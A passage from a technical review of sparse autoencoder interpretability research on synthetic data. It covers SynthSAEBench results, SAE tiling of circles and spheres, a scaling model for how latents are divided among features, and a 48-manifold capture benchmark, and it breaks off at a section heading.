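The MCC compares only directions, so it is much less sensitive to the L0. In Chanin's runs, the MCC stayed level or rose slightly as the L0 increased. A researcher who chose the L0 by MCC could end up with an SAE whose latents fire far too often.

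### Matching pursuit in a crowded space

On the small trees, matching pursuit had exactly recovered every planted feature when siblings were orthogonal, but in SynthSAEBench it has the lowest F1 of the five. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features, so that fewer dimensions meant more superposition. All the SAEs had an L0 of 25.

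As superposition grew, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for the other four SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit overfits the accidental overlaps between features.

After each step of the algorithm, part of what remains of the sample comes from features that have no latent. With 4,096 directions to choose from, one will still overlap with that part by chance. If the directions are random, the best one removes about 2% of the remainder's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 6% in 256. Each such step improves the reconstruction but makes a latent fire when it shouldn't.

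The benchmark tested a modified version of the method that Costa and colleagues proposed. Their SAE stopped selecting latents when little of the sample was left to reconstruct, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made it select a fixed number for every sample. They left out early stopping because it complicates training and hadn't been shown to help. A stopping rule might prevent some of the wrong firings, but probably not all, because the features without latents always leave part of the sample unexplained. The small trees didn't have this problem because every planted feature could have its own latent.

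### Which results isolate hierarchy

The experiment that varies the number of dimensions isolates the effect of superposition fairly well, because the features and their firing rates stay the same. No experiment isolates the effect of hierarchy in this way.

The closest one uses deeper trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept 128 roots but gave each parent two children instead of four and extended the trees to depth 6. Each tree then has 127 features, so 16,256 of the 16,384 features belong to a tree. The results followed the same general pattern, so the ranking doesn't depend on one particular tree shape. But the change affects depth, branching and the share of features in trees all at once, and the comparison doesn't include data without a hierarchy.

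A second ablation varied the random correlations from none to about four times the typical size in the standard model. As the correlations grew, explained variance increased for every SAE except Matryoshka, an exception Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to latents that had stopped firing. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. Hedging would be expected to improve reconstruction and worsen detection, but the effect was small, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that superposition and hierarchy outweighed it. The run with no random correlations still included all the trees, so it doesn't show how SAEs perform on independent features.

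They also varied how much each feature's strength fluctuates. Larger fluctuations raised MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE. Their explanation is that strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

The published ablations therefore don't show how much of the gap between an F1 of 0.88 and a perfect score comes from hierarchy. The natural comparison, which the generator already allows, would remove the parent and child rules but keep the directions and final firing rates. Plascencia made a similar comparison with 256 features and found that ordinary SAEs failed just as badly without hierarchy.

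### Is the linear assumption to blame?

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a linear direction by construction, yet none of the SAEs recovers the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and the way researchers train them, not the assumption that features are linear. A common explanation for SAEs' disappointing results on language models is that the models' features may not be linear directions.

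The obvious objection is that the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as the benchmark has features. Even a perfectly trained SAE hedges when it is this narrow, mixing features together in its latents, which lowers its MCC.

They reply that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features, and that nobody knows how many true features there are. They therefore consider it neither realistic nor fair to train an SAE with exactly as many latents as planted features. This is a good reason to test narrow SAEs, but it doesn't show how much of their failure comes from being narrow.

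Later work by Chanin gives a partial answer. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly proposed changes to the SAE, tested them on SynthSAEBench and wrote up the results, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. The SAEs still had 4,096 latents, but their F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching that of the supervised probes, and their MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A reader who had tried the same thing reported an F1 of 0.989.

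The most surprising change was to the encoder. After computing its activations, the improved SAE passes the reconstruction error back through the encoder and uses 30% of the result to correct the activations. The agent adapted this from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. Using more than three rounds of correction increased the explained variance but made the latents track the planted features less well, much as matching pursuit had. Other changes included gradually lowering the number of active latents during training and sorting the latents by how often they fire before forming the Matryoshka prefixes.

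The objection therefore doesn't hold for F1. An SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features can still detect the features it learns about as well as a supervised probe. This surprised Chanin, who had expected hedging to prevent it. The earlier SAEs' 0.09 shortfall in F1 came from their design and training.

The objection is partly right about the MCC. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 columns on the true activations of the features, as if the encoder were perfect, and it reached an MCC of only about 0.87. The remaining gap to 1 comes from the narrow width combined with the reconstruction loss, so a better encoder can't close it. Better SAEs could close only the gap between 0.79 and 0.87, the smaller part of the shortfall.

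These gains are far larger than the differences between seeds, so they aren't just noise. But they may be specific to the benchmark, because the agent tuned every choice on a single synthetic model. Chanin suspected that this tuning explains part of the success and had not confirmed any improvement on language models.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs that had a latent for every feature. Their synthetic data had 3,200 features that fired independently in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of them with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the features were recoverable, and hierarchy, correlation or a shortage of latents can't explain the BatchTopK SAE's failure. When the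 firing rates varied widely, as they do in SynthSAEBench, even the TopK SAE recovered only 43%.

So SAEs can fail even when every feature is linear, and better training can fix some of those failures. But the benchmark's features are linear by design, so these results can't show whether a language model's features are linear too. SAEs could fail on a language model both because the SAEs are flawed and because some of the model's features aren't linear.

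Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this limit. They also note that their trees and correlations are simplified, and that nobody knows how crowded a language model's features are or how much hierarchy they form. They knowingly left out feature manifolds. They hope to add them later but expect that scoring an SAE on them will be hard.

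## Points on a circle or a sphere, and the competition with rare features

When the planted features are separate directions, a perfect SAE needs exactly one latent for each, but a continuous variable has no obvious correct number of latents. Michaud and colleagues therefore trained SAEs of many widths on points from a single manifold and measured how the loss fell as they added latents. They were concerned that if thousands of latents can each lower the loss a little on one common manifold, the SAE with the lowest loss may use them there and miss rarer features altogether.

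### Tiling a circle

The simplest data set was the unit circle, on which Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs of several sizes, including 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, each covered a shorter arc of the circle and the loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after the SAE had dozens of latents.

Four latents that point right, up, left and down are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. This is subspace capture, because the same four latents cover the whole circle. At 30 degrees, for example, the "right" latent fires at 0.87 and the "up" latent at 0.50. These activations add up to 1.37, while a latent that pointed straight at 30 degrees would need an activation of only 1. Adding latents that point in more directions therefore reduces the L1 penalty.

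The size of the saving follows from some trigonometry. Suppose n decoder directions of length 1 are evenly spaced, so that neighbours are δ = 2π/n apart. A point between two neighbours is at an angle φ from the first and δ − φ from the second. To rebuild it exactly from these two, their activations must be

sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ

which add up to

cos(φ − δ/2)/cos(δ/2)

This sum is 1 when the point lies on one of the two directions and largest when it lies halfway between them. Its average over all points is

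tan(π/n)/(π/n)

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Arc on which each latent fires | Mean L1 | Highest L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 1.273 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 45° | 90° | 1.055 | 1.082 |
| 24 | 15° | 30° | 1.006 | 1.009 |

The mean can't fall below 1, because the activations on directions of length 1 must total at least 1 to reach a point at distance 1. For large n the excess over 1 is about π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of latents cuts the excess by about three quarters. L0 doesn't improve as n grows in this scheme, because two latents are active on almost every point.

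These values are an idealised bound because they leave out the encoder. On the circle, a latent's encoder produces a cosine curve plus an offset, which the ReLU cuts off at zero. With four latents this can match the formula exactly, because δ is 90 degrees and sin(δ − φ)/sin δ equals cos φ. With more than four, the required activation has a sharp peak at the latent's own direction, while a cosine has a rounded top. Suppose there are eight latents, and the offset is chosen so that each fires at 1 on its own direction and reaches 0 at its neighbours'. Halfway between two latents, each should fire at 0.54 but fires at 0.74, and the reconstructed point is 37% too far from the centre. Training an SAE involves a trade-off between such errors and the L1 penalty. The bound also ignores that a trained SAE can shrink its activations to reduce the penalty, which adds a small error.

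### Hollow and filled spheres

Michaud and colleagues then studied spheres in more dimensions. They trained each SAE for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points, with an L1 penalty of 0.1. The penalty multiplied each activation by the length of the latent's decoder column, so that the SAE couldn't reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

On hollow spheres, where every point is at distance 1 from the centre, the loss fell gradually as the number of latents n increased. On the higher-dimensional spheres, it showed no plateau up to at least 10,000 latents. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the loss on spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions fell roughly as n^−0.05, so a hundred times as many latents lowered it by only about 21%.

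When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off once the number of latents reached about twice the embedding dimension, or about 16 latents for a sphere in eight dimensions. These data sets are thick shells, though "filled spheres" is a convenient name. Michaud and colleagues think the SAEs had learned a basis, with one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. The loss levelled off at the same point for JumpReLU SAEs, which they trained with a different sparsity penalty.

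Filled spheres are probably more realistic, because a feature in a neural network can vary in strength as well as in value. For instance, if the angle on a circle represents the day of the week, the radius can represent how strongly the day is present. Michaud and colleagues think this result is probably the strongest argument that manifolds are not a problem for SAEs.

### Why a varying radius prevents tiling

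A latent that fires only on a narrow arc needs a negative offset. Suppose its encoder direction has length 1 and its offset is −t. It then fires on a point at radius r and angle φ from its direction only if

r cos φ > t

The width of the arc therefore depends on the radius. The table compares a latent with no offset to one whose arc is 90 degrees wide at radius 1 (t = 0.707).

| Radius | Arc, t = 0.707 | Highest activation, t = 0.707 | Arc, no offset | Highest activation, no offset |
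|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 180° | 0.5 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.29 | 180° | 1 |
| 2 | 139° | 1.29 | 180° | 2 |

Eight such latents could tile the circle at radius 1, but at radius 0.5 none of them would fire, and at radius 2 their arcs would overlap too much. The activations would also be wrong, because doubling the radius from 1 to 2 multiplies the highest activation by 4.4. A latent without an offset has neither problem, since its arc is the same at every radius and its activation is proportional to the radius.

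However, adding more latents doesn't help if they have no offsets. Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions, where n is even and at least four. For any given point, one latent in each opposite pair fires, and the active latents reconstruct the point exactly if their activations are multiplied by 4/n. The mean L1 is then 4/π, or 1.273, times the radius, whether there are 4 latents or 400. Four latents already reach the lowest value possible without offsets, which explains the plateau at twice the embedding dimension. Training could in principle find a better mixture of latents with and without offsets, but it didn't in these experiments.

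The same geometry appears in more general work on SAE encoders. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each latent of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. This boundary passes through the origin only when the offset is zero, and in that case whether the latent fires does not depend on the input's distance from the origin.

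*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that whether a latent is active in a TopK SAE also depends on the other latents. If the offsets are zero, doubling the radius doubles every encoder output and leaves their order unchanged. The same latents are therefore active at every radius for a given angle, so a TopK SAE can divide up a filled circle by angle. With one active latent per sample, its average squared error would be 18% of the squared radius with 4 latents, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. With two active latents per sample, four latents along the axis directions give a perfect reconstruction, so adding more can't reduce the error.

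So the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found may not occur in TopK SAEs whose k is smaller than the manifold's embedding dimension. They tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *The Geometric Wall*. They made 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions, each starting as a flat patch with 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions, and bent all but 13 by adding random waves. They then trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. The flat patches gave almost no error, as expected, because 32 active latents can easily span them.

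On the bent patches, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the differences in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at 4,096 latents, explaining 51% of the differences compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. These figures cover only patches with at least seven intrinsic dimensions. For patches with fewer, 32 latents are enough to span both the patch's own directions and the directions into which it bends.

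Michaud and colleagues had wondered what would happen if a manifold with few intrinsic dimensions rippled through many other dimensions, and the bent patches are an example. The distance from the centre varied here too, yet adding latents kept reducing the error. But Zaher and colleagues measured only the error, not which latents fired where, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the latents tiled the patches.

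### Dividing the latents among features

A language model has many features, and a latent used to tile a circle can't represent any of the others. If the L1 penalty is 0.1 and we ignore shrinkage, going from 4 to 8 latents on a circle lowers the loss by about 0.022 on each sample that contains the circle, or 0.0055 per added latent. Using one latent for a new discrete feature of strength 1 removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the loss by 0.9 on each sample that contains that feature. Tiling is therefore the better use of a latent only if the new feature is more than about 165 times rarer than the circle. For the step from 8 to 24 latents, the new feature would have to be about 2,900 times rarer.

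Differences of that size are plausible in a language model, which may have a few very common features and a great many rare ones. Michaud and colleagues turned the trade into a general model. Let pᵢ be the share of samples in which feature i appears, nᵢ the number of latents that represent it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the lowest average loss those latents can achieve on it. The best SAE with N latents then minimises

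p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N.

For the losses to add up like this, each latent must fire for only one feature, its decoder direction must lie in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features must be at right angles. The squared errors then add by Pythagoras's theorem, and the sparsity penalties add because each active latent belongs to one feature.

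Absorption and superposition both violate these assumptions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and accept the assumptions "for the sake of expedience". The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation, but Plascencia's crowded toy data gives reason to doubt this.

If every feature is discrete, the solution is simple. A feature has a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one, and a second latent adds nothing, so the N latents go to the N most common features. Suppose also that the frequencies follow a power law,

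pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

where i is the feature's rank from most to least common. The features left out then contribute a loss proportional to N^−α. An SAE with twice as many latents finds twice as many features.

### When latents pile up on common manifolds

Now suppose that every feature is a manifold on which the loss falls as n^−β. One more latent on feature i then lowers the total loss by about

βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β)

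In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature that has latents, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

Let K be the rank of the rarest feature that still gets a latent. Since that feature has about one, nᵢ is about (K/i)^γ, and the total number of latents is

N ≈ K^γ × (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + K^−γ)

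Everything depends on how the sum in brackets grows with K. If α is smaller than β, γ is below 1 and the sum grows as K^(1−γ). The two powers combine to make N proportional to K, so the SAE finds a constant share of one new feature per added latent. If α is larger than β, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number. N is then proportional to K^γ, which means that

K ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

| | α smaller than β | α larger than β |
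|---|---|---|
| Features found | proportional to N | proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Features found per latent | approaches a constant | falls towards zero |
| Total loss | proportional to N^−α | proportional to N^−β |
| Result of ten times as many latents, for α = 0.5 | ten times as many features (β = 1) | five times as many features (β = 0.05) |

Michaud and colleagues call the second case pathological. Most of the new latents would cut common manifolds into finer pieces, but the loss still follows a smooth power law, so a researcher who watched only the loss would think the SAE was working well.

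The mathematics comes from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which applied it to whole neural networks. In that paper's model, a network divides its capacity among clusters of data, and its error on each cluster falls as n^(−c/D), where D is the cluster's intrinsic dimension and c depends on the type of network. When D is large, adding capacity reduces the error slowly.

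### One manifold against millions of discrete features

The derivation assumes that every feature is a manifold, which is extreme. Michaud and colleagues therefore ran a numerical simulation in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the others were discrete. They set α to 0.5 and solved for the best allocation of latents, without training an SAE. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

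This outcome can be checked by hand. If all frequencies are measured relative to the manifold's, a latent for the discrete feature at rank K reduces the loss by K^−1.5, and adding one more latent to the n already on the manifold reduces it by βn^−(1+β). With β = 0.05 and 100 million latents in total, the two are equal when K is about 2.9 million, which leaves about 97 million latents on the manifold. Even one common manifold can therefore take up most of a very large SAE, provided that the loss on it keeps falling as n^−0.05.

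The filled spheres don't meet that condition. For a manifold in eight dimensions, the SAE would use about 16 latents, 15 more than for a discrete feature, and then add no more. The danger is with hollow spheres, and their value of β needs a closer look.

### Is β really as low as 0.05?

Michaud and colleagues got 0.05 by measuring the slope of the total loss, but part of that loss can never disappear. With an L1 penalty of 0.1, even a latent that points exactly at a sample leaves a loss of 0.0975. In eight dimensions, 16 latents along the axes already bring the loss down to just over 0.2, so nearly half of what remains would stay no matter how many latents were added.

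Such a floor makes a curve look flatter than the part that is still falling. For SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, Zaher and colleagues estimated exponents between 0.12 and 0.23 when they ignored the floor and between 0.38 and 0.40 when they allowed for it.

The allocation depends only on the part of the loss that falls as latents are added, because a constant doesn't change how much one more latent reduces the loss. That part can be estimated for an ideal encoder on a hollow sphere. Covering a surface of intrinsic dimension D with patches of width w takes a number of latents n proportional to w^(−D), and the excess L1 on each patch is proportional to w². The excess therefore falls as n^(−2/D). For the circle this gives n^(−2), which agrees with the exact formula. For a sphere in eight dimensions, D is 7 and the exponent is about 0.29. If the excess falls at this rate from its value at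 16 latents, the total loss would have an apparent exponent of about 0.08 between 100 and 10,000 latents, not far from the measured 0.05.

On this estimate, a hollow circle is harmless for any plausible α, and only hollow manifolds with several intrinsic dimensions can take up latents without limit. Repeating the hand calculation with β = 0.29 raises the number of discrete features found fivefold, from 2.9 million to about 14.5 million, which is still a small share of the 100 million latents. The true number might be higher, because the manifold's loss can fall from 1 towards zero in the simulation, whereas on a hollow sphere the latents beyond the first 16 can save only part of the sparsity penalty. This difference affects how many latents the manifold takes up but not the threshold between the two cases.

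### Estimating α from how often latents fire

The comparison also depends on how quickly features become rare. To estimate this rate, α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fired and measured the slope of firing frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They wrote that this would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponded to one feature.

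That reading doesn't fit their formula. If pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α), the slope is −(1 + α), so slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 give α = −0.43 and −0.26. Values of 0.5 to 0.7 would be about right if the frequency were proportional to i^−α, which is how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define the exponent in SynthSAEBench.

An α of 0.5 to 0.7 is far above 0.05 and would put the SAEs in the pathological case. The corrected α is negative, which would put them in the harmless case because it is below any positive β. Michaud and colleagues assume a positive α in their derivation, so their formula for the total loss doesn't apply here. Their rule for dividing the latents still does, and it gives a γ below 1.

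Other estimates fall in between. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports slopes from −1.00 to −1.20 in the middle of the range. Michaud and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, assuming that a language model's own scaling law reflects how often its features occur. Two published scaling laws have exponents of 0.07 and 0.34, which give α directly because they describe how a loss falls.

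| Evidence | α | If β is 0.05 | If β is 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | −0.43 | harmless | harmless |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | −0.26 | harmless | harmless |
| *Progressive Coding* SAEs | 0 to 0.20 | either | harmless |
| Language-model scaling law, lower exponent | 0.07 | pathological | harmless |
| Language-model scaling law, higher exponent | 0.34 | pathological | pathological |

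None of these figures measures true feature frequencies. Absorption and latents that represent combinations of features both change the firing frequencies. Tiling also distorts the curve. If a manifold appears in 10% of samples and 1,000 latents tile it, with two active at a time, each latent fires on only 0.02% of samples. One very common feature then shows up as 1,000 rare latents with equal frequencies, which flattens that part of the curve. So tiling could produce the shallow slope that seems to rule it out.

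A single power law may also be too simple. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a power law with a shifted rank fitted latent frequencies very well between ranks 100 and 20,000. But in *Progressive Coding*, the rarest latents fired less often than a power law predicts. If true features behave the same way, a very wide SAE gains less from learning rare features than α suggests, and tiling becomes more attractive as SAEs grow.

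The overall loss gives a rough check that doesn't depend on latent frequencies. In the allocation model, it falls with the smaller of the exponents α and β. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports an exponent of about 0.26 for TopK SAEs on activations from the small language model GPT-2, and 0.04 on random Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. Points drawn from this noise lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, so the noise resembles a hollow sphere of very high dimension. If hollow manifolds with a β of 0.05 dominated GPT-2's activations, the exponent for GPT-2 should have been close to the one for the noise.

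This is only weak evidence, because those SAEs minimised reconstruction error with a fixed number of active latents, and the model's assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in GPT-2. Michaud and colleagues checked how closely decoder directions cluster in Gemma Scope but still left the question open. Their sphere experiments had only one manifold in each sample, whereas *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* mixes several.

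## Forty-eight manifolds mixed together

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) uses synthetic data to test how an SAE handles several manifolds at once. Each sample is a sum of points from four of 48 manifolds, and the SAE receives only the sum. A good reconstruction requires latents that reflect which manifolds are present and where the point lies on each.

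### How the benchmark makes a sample

The 48 manifolds are eight shapes in six variants each. The shapes include a version of the torus that needs four dimensions and the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension | What differs between variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | 1 | length |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | radius |
| Disk | 2 | 2 | radius |
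| Helix | 1 | 3 | pitch |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | radius |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 | width |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 3 | length and height |
| Torus | 2 | 4 | the two radii |

Bhalla and colleagues then scaled every manifold to the same size. They drew 50,000 points from each one, subtracted the average point and divided by the root-mean-square distance from it. Without this step, the largest Swiss rolls would have dominated the loss and the smallest circles would have looked like noise. The scaling also makes variants that differ only in size identical. All six circles become the same circle, and the same happens with the spheres, disks and segments, so the benchmark has at most 28 distinct shapes.

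Each of the 48 manifolds still has its own random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. For each sample, the generator picks four manifolds with equal probability, picks a point uniformly on each, and adds the four points and a negligible amount of noise. Each manifold therefore appears in one sample out of twelve on average.

The embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, so in principle the manifolds could all have been orthogonal to one another. Their random orientations make them overlap a little, but the space is much less crowded than Plascencia's, which had four times as many features as dimensions.

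Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, using nine values of k from 3 to 25. The loss was the absolute rather than squared reconstruction error, plus a term to revive latents that had stopped firing. They scored the SAEs on another million samples.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let e be a manifold's embedding dimension. An SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if there is a single set S of e latents such that, for every point m on the manifold,

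‖m − Σ fⱼ(m)dⱼ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents j in S

Here fⱼ(m) is the activation of latent j at that point and dⱼ is its decoder direction. S stays the same for the whole manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire about its paper, compares the latents in S to a coordinate system for the manifold, though not the most natural one, since the axes are straight and the manifold is curved.

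Under shattering, the sets of latents that fire at different points hardly overlap. Under dilution, they overlap a lot, but no set of e or fewer latents satisfies the inequality. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst of these for interpretability, because the joint activity of many latents still encodes the geometry but has no clear organisation.

Their main measure of capture is the restricted R², which they compute as follows:

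1. Take all the samples that contain the manifold, and record the manifold's true contribution to each.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variance in these contributions. Remove the part along that direction and repeat until there are n latents.
3. Keep the activations of those n latents, set all others to zero, and decode.
4. Compute the explained variance of the result, with the true contributions as the target.

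A value close to 1 at n = e indicates capture. Bhalla and colleagues also tried values of n up to two latents above and below e.

The support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of the samples containing the manifold, after discarding each latent's weakest activations. The 10% threshold helps exclude latents that belong to other manifolds, since each of the other 47 is present in only 3/47, or 6.4%, of these samples. But it can also exclude latents that tile the manifold finely. If 20 latents each fired on a separate 5% of a circle's points, the circle's support size would be zero.

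Receptive field spread measures how much of the manifold a typical latent covers. For each latent in the support, Bhalla and colleagues compute the average distance between the points where it fires. They then divide the median over latents by the average distance between points on the whole manifold. A spread near 0 means latents respond to tight clusters, and a spread of 1 means they fire all over the manifold.

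### Testing the definition on a centred circle

Subtracting the average point centres every circle at the origin, which causes a problem for the definition of capture. With 512 latents to choose from, the activations that a TopK SAE keeps are almost always positive, so two latents that point right and up can reach only the upper right quarter of the circle. Any two latents with non-negative activations can reach at most a wedge of less than 180 degrees, so they can't capture a centred circle, even though its embedding dimension is 2. Capturing the circle takes at least three latents, and four that point right, up, left and down can capture it with a simple linear encoder.

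A well-chosen decoder offset would solve the problem for a circle that is always present. If the offset is (−1, −1), a point on the circle is

(−1, −1) + (1 + cos θ)(1, 0) + (1 + sin θ)(0, 1)

and neither activation is ever negative. In the benchmark, however, each circle is absent from eleven samples out of twelve. The two latents would have to fire at 1 on all of those just to cancel the offset, which uses up two of the k activations for nothing.

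Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Structuring Sparsity*, a follow-up from the same group. Non-negative activations confine a group of latents to a cone, a restriction the manifolds don't require.

How much this affects the scores can be worked out for one circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced latents, ignoring the other manifolds.

| Latents on the circle | Active at each point | Restricted R² with two latents | Support size | Spread |
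|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, each firing on half the circle | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 4, each firing on a quarter | 1 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 8, each firing on an eighth | 1 | 0.24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 16, each firing on half | 8 | 0.22 | 16 | 0.7 |

Together, the four latents in the top row reconstruct every point on the circle perfectly, which is as close to capture as a non-negative code can get, but their restricted R² is only 0.50. Allowing four latents may not raise it, because once the procedure has removed the parts along "right" and "up", no variance is left for "left" and "down" to explain.

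So a moderate restricted R² doesn't rule out a compact group, and it barely distinguishes one from a coarse tiling with four latents that activate one at a time. Spread and support help tell these cases apart. Shattering has a low spread, while dilution, as in the bottom row, has a high spread and a large support.

### Why capture peaks at a small k

In the benchmark, capture was best near k = 4. It worsened at lower k because the SAE shattered the manifolds, and at higher k because of dilution.

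Shattering at low k has a good theoretical explanation. Reconstructing a manifold exactly takes e active latents, but a rough local approximation takes only one. As Fel and colleagues point out, a tight limit on active latents therefore favours many latents that each cover a small region.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many. Suppose that at most a latents may fire for a manifold of radius r, that a is smaller than e, and that every point must be reconstructed to within ε. The number of latents needed is then at least

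C(r/ε)^((e − a)/a)

where C doesn't depend on ε. On a circle with one active latent the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes twice as many latents. On an ordinary sphere it takes four times as many with one active latent, but only about 1.4 times as many with two. Once a reaches e, the bound no longer applies, and e latents are enough for no error at all. This last step allows negative activations.

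The proof assumes that the manifold fills a patch of the sphere of radius r in its subspace. Circles and spheres do, but a helix is too thin to fill one, so the formula doesn't cover all eight shapes.

An even simpler problem at k = 3 is that the SAE has too few active latents to give each of the sample's four manifolds its own. At k = 4, it has enough.

But one active latent per manifold isn't nearly enough for exact reconstruction. The average embedding dimension is about 2.6, so a typical sample needs 10.5 active latents. The number ranges from 4, when all the manifolds are segments, to 16, when all are tori. The peak near k = 4 therefore can't mean the SAE captures all four manifolds in a typical sample.

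A result in an appendix to the paper fits this count much better. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by their firing patterns, using a method described below, and the groups matched the manifolds most clearly when k was about 8 to 16. Different manifolds shared latents at lower k, and the latents of a single manifold split into several groups at higher k.

The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Restricted R² depends on how much of a manifold's contribution passes through a few latents. On the centred circle, a coarse tiling with one active latent scored 0.41, while 16 overlapping latents scored 0.22 despite reconstructing every point perfectly. Raising k lets the SAE spread each manifold over more latents, which can lower the restricted R² even as the reconstruction improves. Grouping by firing patterns, however, can succeed with any number of latents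 per manifold, as long as their firings depend on one another.

This is probably the main reason the optima differ, though the calculation covers only an isolated circle. The SAEs also had plenty of latents to spread out, since two opposite latents for each of the 126 dimensions would have used only 252 of the 512 available.

The best k for this data depends on the goal. Someone who wants a few latents per manifold would choose about 4, and someone who plans to assemble the groups afterwards would choose about 10.

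### When theory guarantees capture

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when good reconstruction implies capture. It involves the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its latents. Suppose that the dictionary contains e latents that exactly span the manifold's subspace, that the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold to within λ, and that

μ < 1/(2e − 1)

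Then the SAE captures the manifold at a precision proportional to λ. The limit on coherence is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a shape that needs three dimensions, and 1/7, or about 0.143, for the four-dimensional torus.

These limits are attainable. For n directions in d dimensions, the coherence can't be lower than

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

which is about 0.077 for 512 directions in 128 dimensions. But a dictionary has to be unusually well spread out to get below even the limit for a circle. Among 512 random directions, the closest pair would typically have a cosine of just under 0.4.

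Tiling also breaks the condition. If eight latents divide a circle evenly, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Because μ is a maximum over the whole dictionary, a single tiled manifold removes the guarantee for all the others. We therefore can't learn much from the theorem about when training avoids tiling, since a dictionary that satisfies the condition has no finely tiled manifolds.

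The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised sparse solver, which computes the activations from the learned dictionary after training. The solver uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits all the activations after each selection. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, with more latents than dimensions, a low error alone doesn't guarantee that the right latents are active. A trained encoder computes the activations in one linear step followed by TopK, and they aren't guaranteed to match the solver's.

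The solver may also use negative activations, so the centred circle can be included again. If activations had to be non-negative, covering the circle with latents in its plane would take at least three, and any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. This exceeds the limit of 1/3, so no such dictionary can satisfy the theorem's condition.

Finally, the theorem concerns points on one manifold, but every sample in the benchmark mixes four, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the data the SAEs were trained on. Applying the same kind of condition to a whole sample with ten active latents would require a coherence below 1/19 (about 0.053), which is impossible for 512 directions in 128 dimensions. However, such conditions are worst-case guarantees, and sparse solvers often succeed without them.

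### Grouping latents by when they fire

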